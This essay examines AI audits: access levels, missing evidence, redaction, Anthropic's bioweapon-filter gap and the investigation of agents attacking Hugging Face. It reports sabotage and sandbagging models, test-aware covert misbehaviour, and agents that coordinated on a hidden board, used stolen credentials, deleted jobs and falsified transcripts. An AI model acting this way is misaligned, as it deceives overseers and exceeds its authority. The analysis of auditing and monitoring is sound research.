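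The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The averages hid clear evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A couple of hours of human work therefore contributed more than the large number of machine queries would suggest. But the researcher did this work at Anthropic, and the models misbehaved mainly on tasks that looked like the company's internal work. Outsiders who don't know that work would probably find it harder to write the right tests.

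### When deeper access doesn't help

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, which made it possible to compare tools on many models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to identify each model's behaviour using ordinary chat and at most one other tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

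With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. A white-box tool that adjusted the target model's internal state to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. A black-box tool did best, at 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different texts, had the target model continue each one, and gave the investigator the whole collection. When the investigator had to write such texts itself, one at a time, it did no better than with chat. The gain thus came from more varied queries, which are a kind of effort.

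This doesn't show that a public chat window is enough. The winning tool made the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which ordinary chatbot users can't do. Its advantage came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the investigator often used the white-box tools too little, failed to pick out the useful signals, or failed to turn those signals into a good guess, so a more skilled auditor might have got more out of these tools.

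Skill may not be the whole explanation. In another test, Anthropic had AI models predict a target model's behaviour and let them make five requests to read its *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Predictors given any of three tools for reading activations did no better than one that saw only transcripts, even though each tool had helped in earlier auditing games. The result held across two target models and three families of predictor. A report that lists white-box access should therefore state what the auditors did with it and whether it changed any finding.

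### The debate over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued for going beyond black-box access in 2024, before most of these experiments, in a paper titled "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits". According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones they think of. With white-box access, they can also search inside the model and alter it.

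Other researchers either treated black-box access as a necessary minimum or thought the right level of access depended on the question. The later evidence mostly supports the second view. The fairness task needed only outputs, but the swapped answers were undetectable from outputs alone. Training uncovered a sandbagging model that 160 hours of other work had missed.

Charnock and colleagues turned the general argument into three access levels, which combine access to the model with information and time.

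| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including the model's reasoning, versions that don't refuse, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Adds grey-box access: training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds white-box access: activations and other internals, freer training methods, and the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal test results, how the safeguards perform | Adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access |
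| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Still larger jumps, especially if the release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the EU Code's three standards: "best practice" for AL1, "the state of the art" for AL2 and "more innovative" methods for AL3. This is their own reading, and they expect it to change. Even AL1 requires much more than evaluators have often received. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week and SecureBio had four days with Astra, all of which would fall short of AL1. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that developers could already provide AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

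They also write that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. Yet in their own example, word probabilities can partly make up for an evaluator's lack of time by making each query more informative. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. An auditor who sees only its choices needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that option once, while one who sees the probabilities can read off the 1% after a single attempt.

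Distinguishing between measuring something precisely and detecting it at all makes the two papers easier to reconcile. More queries or better access can sharpen an estimate of something that already shows in the outputs. If it doesn't show, as with a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to try, more queries of the same kind won't reveal it.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing non-profit AVERI, bases its case on models that notice they are being tested. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning.

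Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because the model may not mention that it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, about eight times as often as the model mentioned it. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to get, at a minimum, the raw reasoning, the ability to train the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also proposes parity, meaning outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show they don't need it.

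Apollo sells this kind of evaluation and would benefit from these rules. Its evidence also comes from developers' own work or from a joint project with one, so it doesn't yet show what outsiders would achieve alone. The poor results of white-box tools in AuditBench are a weak counterargument, though, because those tools were meant to help an investigator guess a hidden behaviour, whereas Apollo mainly wants to know whether good behaviour in a test would continue outside it.

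### Why developers restrict access

Developers restrict access partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design, and a competitor could use documents on training data to copy the developer's methods. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

The security concerns are more serious for the public. A version of the model that never refuses would help somebody planning a cyberattack, and an evaluator's notes on how to get past the safeguards would help anybody trying to misuse the model. Full white-box access might help a thief reconstruct parts of the model. Material that auditors want to see may also contain personal information. Even ordinary API access has let researchers extract text that a model had memorised from its training data.

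Developers also have practical reasons for restricting access. Someone has to set up the access and supervise the evaluators, and a long evaluation can delay a release or cover a version that the developer has since changed. Charnock and colleagues also mention the reputational damage if worrying behaviour became public. That concern is understandable, but it is a poor reason to restrict an audit, because audits are partly meant to find such behaviour.

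Many of these concerns are more about how auditors get access than how much they get. An API can let evaluators train a model or read its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other industries use accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. A fixed contact person and common standards such as AEF-1 would reduce the burden on staff. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with most of the risks.

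The more ambitious technical remedies are less ready. *Secure enclaves*, which are protected areas of a computer, could let an auditor run an agreed analysis without seeing the underlying data, but they still require all parties to be online at the same time. *Zero-knowledge proofs* let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing anything else, but they must still become more efficient for very large models. Non-disclosure agreements are easy to arrange but can limit what the public learns about the audit.

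The lie-detection results suggest a compromise between restricted and full access. Goyal and colleagues averaged each internal layer over the reply and compressed it to 256 numbers before giving it to the probes. For three of the four models, a single compressed layer provided most of the benefit of access. A developer could calculate such a summary on its own servers and reveal much less than full white-box access would. The auditor would then have to trust that the numbers came from the right model and the right reply, which is the problem in the swapped-answers task.

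## What can be inferred about an area nobody examined?

In the earlier example, the five-week team asked for the developer's monitoring logs and the developer refused, so the audit produced no evidence about whether the monitoring worked. A reader can still learn something from the refusal, because developers may be more inclined to refuse when something is wrong. But if the report leaves out monitoring altogether, the reader can't tell whether the developer refused or the team never asked.

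### Five reasons for a gap

An area may have gone unexamined because somebody judged it unimportant. How much a reader can infer from this depends on who made the judgement and why. An auditor might explain that a small model failed a basic biology exam, so there was no point in testing whether it could help build a biological weapon. That explanation is modest evidence that the area is safe. If the developer left biology off the list of agreed areas without explanation, the reader can infer almost nothing.

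The auditor may also have lacked the time or skill to examine the area. An auditor short of time will probably start where trouble seems most likely, so the areas it skips may be slightly safer than average. However, the developer often sets the timetable, and it can restrict the audit without refusing any requests by allowing four days for a job that needs 20.

Some questions have no good method for answering them yet. For example, nobody can reliably tell how a model will behave in real use if it recognises every test. All developers share this gap, so it is no reason to think worse of one than of another, but it is also no reason to feel reassured about any of them.

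Refused access is more suspicious, although a developer can have good reasons for refusing, such as its customers' privacy. It is worse still if the developer had the auditor's result for an area removed before publication. That area was examined, but if the report doesn't mention the removal, readers can't distinguish it from an area nobody examined.

A redaction statement can address this last possibility. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from AI agents used inside four developers, states at the top that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This statement doesn't cover material that METR never received.

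### Data missing not at random

Statisticians classify gaps in data by whether the reason for the gap is related to the missing value, an approach that goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). If a coin toss decides which records an auditor reads, the unread ones are *missing completely at random*, and the auditor can generalise from the rest. If the auditor skips small models because they are small, the gap depends only on size, which readers can see, and they can fill it using results from other small models. Statisticians confusingly call this *missing at random*. Data are *missing not at random* if the gap depends on the missing value itself, as when people with very high incomes decline to state their income in a survey.

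Anthropic's monitoring of AI use by its own staff shows how one system can have several kinds of gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's description of a monitor that reads a 25% sample of certain high-impact actions by coding agents. If the sample is random, it is a fair guide to the other 75%. But Anthropic also concedes that the system leaves out some agents' work in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict. If a model misbehaved only where it expected no monitoring, a clean sample would not reveal the misbehavior in the missing work.

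When developers refuse access, the resulting data can be missing not at random in the same way. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 developers have a serious flaw in some area, and an auditor asks all 1,000 for access. Those with the flaw refuse 60% of the time, perhaps because some know about it, and those without it refuse 30% of the time, for privacy or convenience. That makes 120 refusals from developers with the flaw and 240 from those without it, so a refusal raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 33% (120 of 360). Granting access lowers the probability to 12.5% (80 of 640), even before the auditor has looked at anything.

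If both groups refuse equally often, the probability stays at 20%. If the developers with the best security were also the most reluctant to show it to outsiders, so that sound ones refused 60% of the time and flawed ones 30%, a refusal would lower the probability to about 11%. For a given starting probability, the effect of a refusal depends only on the ratio of the flawed developers' refusal rate to the sound developers' rate. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI developers, but a reader can sometimes guess it. The ratio is probably close to one for a company that refuses the same logs to every auditor under a policy it published years ago. A reader could reasonably assume a higher ratio for a company that provided the logs last year and refused them this year.

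If a report doesn't say why an area was not examined, the reader has to average over the possible reasons. Suppose that 30% of audit teams run out of time before they can ask for access, regardless of whether the developer has a flaw, and that the remaining developers refuse at the original rates of 60% for those with a flaw and 30% for those without. Out of 1,000 reports, 552 would then have nothing on the area, and 144 of those, or 26%, would concern a flawed developer. One sentence giving the reason would let the reader separate the 300 cases where time ran out, 20% of which involve a flawed developer, from the 252 refusals, 33% of which do.

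A flaw can be much more likely when a result was removed than when the auditor ran out of time. Suppose the auditor examines all 1,000 developers with a detection probability of 90% and no false alarms. The developers get half of the bad results removed, and a tenth of the clean ones for reasons such as trade secrets. Of the 172 results removed, 92 (53%) concern flawed developers. A reader who mistook such a removal for a lack of time would put the probability of a flaw at 20%.

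### When silence gives a developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that nobody should be able to hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose five developers have audit scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can publish its score at no cost but can't lie about it. If none of them publishes, readers assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average of the others is now 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Readers can now tell that the last developer scored 20. Economists call this *unravelling*.

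Inferring a bad score from silence depends on readers knowing that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that silence can persist if some parties have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, because those with bad results can then be mistaken for parties with nothing to disclose. The table applies his argument to developers whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

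| Developers that have an audit result | Score below which they keep it secret | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | – |

In each row, the score in the second column is also what a well-informed reader would assume about a silent developer. If only half of the developers have a result, staying silent therefore protects a developer with a bad result fairly well. It protects them less as audits become more common.

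Once the six companies that signed the White House accord have all hired an auditor, none can plausibly suggest that nobody has been asked to look. They can still suggest that the auditor hasn't finished, because the accord sets no deadline for completing the audit.

Auditors know which requests the developer refused, but the developer decides whether to hire them again, and their contracts may restrict what they publish. Reporting that the developer granted every request, however, reflects well on the developer. If auditors routinely reported this when it was true, readers would begin to wonder whether the developer had refused something when a report didn't include that statement. This would not work if a company could withdraw without the public finding out, as METR's pilot allowed.

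Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory test of this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could show it or stay silent, and another player then guessed it. After a silence, the guesses were too high on average, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them. Readers of AI audits rarely find out afterwards whether they guessed right, so they have even less chance to correct this mistake.

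A company's silence is easier to interpret after a direct question, because the company can't claim that the subject never occurred to it, though it may still not know the answer. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests, the US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a firm involved in the tests, had noticed anything odd before 23 July. Anthropic's reply didn't address the question, so he wrote again and listed what was missing.

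### What a developer may reasonably keep secret

Both theories assume that publishing itself does a developer no harm. Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) and found that developers with mediocre results may then stay silent, as well as those with the worst. If publishing harms a developer as much as a ten-point drop in readers' estimate of its score, and every developer has a result, those with scores below 20 stay silent.

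In AI, disclosing details can do considerable harm, and not only to the company. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives two reasons for redacting text, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. The first is easier for the public to accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses simple ways to disable the monitoring of AI use inside the company, but the public version omits the details. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That seems sensible, since future models might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitors. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, so the omission doesn't mean that no outsider has looked.

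According to the same post, the August report also lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's models from theft, and Anthropic redacts caveats on six of them without identifying the six. A reader with no other information has to give each control a 60% chance of having a hidden caveat. If an argument for the models' security depends on two particular controls, the chance that neither has a hidden caveat is only 13%. Still, this is better than removing the caveats without saying so, which would have led readers to assume that all ten controls worked as described.

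Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review a section of the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model criticised the company for redacting an incident in full. The model considered the incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Readers thus know that something important is missing, the opposite of what they learned from METR's redaction statement. The review is weak evidence on whether the redaction was necessary, because it took 24 minutes and a Claude model was judging claims about Claude models, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

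### How to score the gaps

Anyone who turns an audit into a single score has to decide how to score the areas nobody examined. Suppose an audit examined six of the ten safety areas, and five of the six were clean. The table is based on the assumption that the clean results are correct.

| Treatment of the four unexamined areas | Share of areas without a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 83% |
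| Count them all as flawed | 50% |
| Count them all as sound | 90% |
| Give each a 20% chance of a flaw | 82% |
| Give each a 33% chance of a flaw, as for a refusal | 77% |

Without further assumptions, the answer can only be narrowed to a range of 50% to 90%. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting such *bounds* when data are missing, because any narrower answer depends on a guess about the missing data. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not shrink if more cases were examined within the same six areas, because its width always equals the unexamined share, here 40 percentage points. If some of the clean results came from weak tests, the bottom of the range should be lower than 50%.

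Leaving unexamined areas out of the score also rewards developers for refusing to open them. If another developer opens all ten areas and the auditor finds eight clean, it scores 80% and loses to the developer that opened only six and scored 83%. If unexamined areas counted as failures, the more open developer would win, 80% to 50%. Reporting a range of 50% to 90% for the less open developer correctly leaves the two unranked, because 80% falls within that range.

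### How two indexes treat missing information

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. It has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each only if it has published the required information. Treating missing information as failure is right here because the index measures disclosure, but a low score doesn't mean that a company's models are unsafe.

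The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a zero may partly reflect unwillingness to put in that effort.

The results also suggest that unravelling is incomplete. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the table. The researchers attribute this to companies wanting to avoid a low score but gaining little from a high one. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. A company that stayed silent would then be more likely to lose sales.

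The other index, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety itself. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six categories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public material, supplemented by a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey and came last. Their overall scores averaged 0.58 out of 4.3, compared with 1.83 for the five companies that responded.

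Companies that didn't answer the survey scored more than a point lower as a group, but their silence may not explain the whole gap, since they may also do less about safety. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba didn't and scored 0.87. The Future of Life Institute's summary has a letter grade for every company in every category and no symbol for "could not tell". A reader who sees Mistral's F for risk assessment can't tell whether the reviewers found bad practice or hardly any information.

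The best argument for scoring missing information as failure is that a company expecting a bad result should not get a better score by keeping the auditor out, and a company with a good result can usually publish it. The rule also makes up for readers who aren't suspicious enough of missing information. It works well when disclosure is easy and the company alone decides whether to disclose.

Giving an unexamined area the lowest score works badly when the auditor ran out of time or no method exists, because the company is then penalized for something it couldn't control. It can also push a company into publishing details that help attackers. And it gives the same score to a developer with a dangerous flaw and one about which nobody knows anything, although the first needs to fix the flaw and the second needs an audit. This hardly matters for an index of transparency, but it does for an index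 of safety, where a range or a separate mark for "no evidence" would tell readers more.

### Eleven months without a filter

All these methods require a list of the areas somebody could have examined, and the most instructive recent gap was in an area missing from that list.

Anthropic uses filters called blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. But The Next Web, citing the August Risk Report, reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

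The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. An auditor who asked for all alerts from these platforms would have received an empty list, which would have looked like a clean result even though the detection probability was zero.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The report focused on a small number of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, so a reader who counted areas would have marked biological misuse as examined. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". None of the five reasons quite fits this omission, because nobody had judged the platforms unimportant, run out of time or refused access. This is the completeness problem again, but within a single safety area, where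 a list of ten areas can't reveal it. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the company changed its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Anthropic applied the correction to February as well.

Anthropic had kept the raw conversations, so it could partly fill the gap afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff then read the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly worrying misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

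This is real evidence, but it is weakest where an attacker would most likely have hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions about weapons would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, and one of the 378 was a real attempt, staff had only an 8% chance of reading it. The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous conversations. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would take sustained work.

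Another gap in the August report can't be filled afterwards. According to the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

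Anthropic concluded from the missing filters that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The length of the gap supports this. If a company makes one such mistake a year, it will have an undetected mistake about a twelfth of the time if each takes a month to find, and almost always if each takes 11 months. Mowshowitz also worries about how long such mistakes last. But one case can't show how common they are, partly because a company has little reason to announce that an area it had forgotten turned out to be fine.

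The account of the gap comes from Anthropic itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports but has not done so. Mowshowitz calls the report a moderately positive sign overall, provided Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. The company could probably have kept quiet about the filters, because outsiders had no way of knowing there was anything to disclose, and Dye's theory predicts silence in that situation.

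Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A rival may have checked and found nothing, found the same fault and kept it secret, or never checked. Ranking Anthropic below those companies because of the failures it disclosed would reward them for not publishing.

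## What did the investigators of the Hugging Face incident disclose about their own reach?

Anthropic found and reported the gap in its own filters. Outside investigators can also disclose gaps in their own work, and a 91-page report from August 2026 does so in unusual detail. It covers a July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was putting them through a hacking test. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model used only internally.

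The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they explain what they agreed to examine, how long they had, what they could access and how much of the relevant material they think they saw.

### Seven questions and 18 days

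On 29 July the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned about it, whether they tried to conceal it, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The others resemble questions that METR had recently proposed for investigations of this kind.

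METR had wanted much more, however, and thought outsiders should be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

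Of the ten safety areas, the team therefore examined only model behaviour, and only in one incident. It did not examine internal monitoring, security or incident response, although the incident raised obvious questions about all three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach. OpenAI discussed these areas in its own report, published the same day as the team's, but the team did not see that report beforehand, and confirming its claims was out of scope.

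OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository that day, and the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The team's own evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly all the evidence came from the last seven days. For the first 11, the team saw only one transcript, and OpenAI attested that no critical steps were missing.

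Greenblatt's summary of the report, published under the same title (2026), and Forlini both give the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which was only the last week of the actual scope. This makes the coverage look better than it was, because readers won't notice the 11 days with almost no evidence.

### Eighteen person-days and $400,000

OpenAI first offered the team two days in its offices, then invited it back twice, for a total of six days. Three people working six days put in 18 person-days, about an eighth of what the invented five-week team had. Cotra says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that they stayed until ten each night. The total leaves out the time they spent writing and revising elsewhere. On site, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

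The team also used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models. METR accepted the credits for free but took no payment. Their value works out to about $22,000 per person-day on site, and the total alone falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire engagement at their lowest level. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the limit on the team's use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

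Either figure alone would be misleading. Eighteen person-days is far too little time to read the material, and a reader who saw only the $400,000 would expect a much larger investigation than three people could supervise.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The team worked mainly from a copy of the message board and from transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It could study this material only in OpenAI's offices. It could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for any further data it wanted.

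| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 25–30% of messages about the attack | More about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of activity on the board | Who wrote nearly every message, and how the agents' joint projects developed |

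OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so by searching for signs of intrusion, and the team couldn't tell what this search had missed. On 3 August the team proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that gathering it all would take substantial extra time, so the team continued with what it had, on the understanding that it would state the limits clearly.

During the second visit, the team measured those limits by searching its transcripts for who wrote each of 15 messages about the attack. It could trace only three, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48% for the share that could be traced. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and traced 25% of them, narrowing the interval to about 20% to 30%. It judged the true figure to be slightly higher because the search missed some authors. OpenAI then collected a much larger set of transcripts and invited the team back,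 so measuring the gap helped to close most of it.

The new set followed a simple rule that the team could understand and test. It contained all 1,196 transcripts from the hacking test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped with it, this made about 1,300 transcripts.

Cotra told the Indian Express that the investigators' view "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. They discovered that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, by making it look as if they had run different commands. They also found that they had misread "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, as a stage of some project when it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators.

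More data may not be the only reason the team found the falsified transcripts. It ran a new search for tampering on its third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it, so extra time and better questions probably helped too. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its report could have been fully honest about its limits without mentioning falsified transcripts.

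### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate the coverage of the final set, the team drew 100 messages at random from those on the main board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the exact action that had produced each message. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent responsible, but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a technical reset had erased part of it. It could not trace the remaining message to anyone. (The appendix also breaks these cases down in a table whose rows add up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

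Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, because 99 of the 100 messages traced back to one of them. They estimate that the transcripts capture only "a bit over 90%" of the activity, because some are incomplete.

The sample supports the second estimate better than the first. For 99 out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval is 94.6% to almost 100%. If the true share were only 95%, about 4% of samples this size would still give 99 or more, so "over 95%" is reasonable, but "well over" is a little stronger than 100 messages can establish. For 93 out of 100, the interval is 86% to 97%. The team also used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with that range.

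These intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample, not for mistakes in the tracing. When OpenAI searched the transcripts more carefully for the author of each of the 15 messages from the second visit, it found six instead of three. Such misses make coverage look worse than it is, while any message the AI agent credited to the wrong author would make it look better.

### What the 90% is a share of

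The figure's denominator is the activity on one message board during one week, so it does not cover the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, or events after 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also accessed credentials tied to several internal systems.

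If the excluded weeks held as much relevant activity as the week the team sampled, total coverage would be about 45%. The excluded weeks could have held much more or much less, and tracing more messages from the sampled week would not help determine how much.

The excluded days also weaken the evidence on the days in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The agents could have altered or deleted messages from the week before, and any deleted messages would be missing from the sample of 100. The team thinks tampering is unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. However, it had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

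Even within the sampled week, the test could find missing authors only if they had written on the main board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of that board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board could therefore be missing from the transcripts without lowering the coverage estimate. The earlier set of transcripts reduces this risk somewhat, because OpenAI chose it by looking for signs of intrusion instead.

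Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through its software repository. The team found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Based on its own searches, the team believes that only a small minority of the relevant communication went through channels outside the repository.

### What the AI agents read, and what people read

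The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 19 days to finish a transcript of three million tokens. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, but mostly the parts that the agents had picked out.

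GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk told the Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents it examined. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

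The AI analysts also made more ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the team did not notice for some time, and another invented differences between two datasets. The team expects there are more errors it hasn't caught. It also says it cannot rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, although it noticed none.

The team had AI agents search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but on its third visit it had little time to read the analysis of three of them: large joint projects, team structures, and attempts to evade security checks. A reader told only that the team had searched every transcript for evasion might assume that somebody had studied the results.

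Missed cases weaken the report's reassuring findings more than its alarming ones. The team found only a few fairly weak examples of attempts to deceive humans, and warns that it may have missed stronger ones. Even the search that found the 96 falsified transcripts missed several cases that the team knew about. The true number is therefore probably higher than 96, and the finding "rarely tried to deceive humans" could be wrong.

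The team thinks human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it also says people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, and the length of the transcripts supports this.

### The dispute over the terms

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the investigators got only six days, a narrow scope and no access to the main model. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also points to the six days and the reliance on AI agents, and calls the result "not exactly a complete study".

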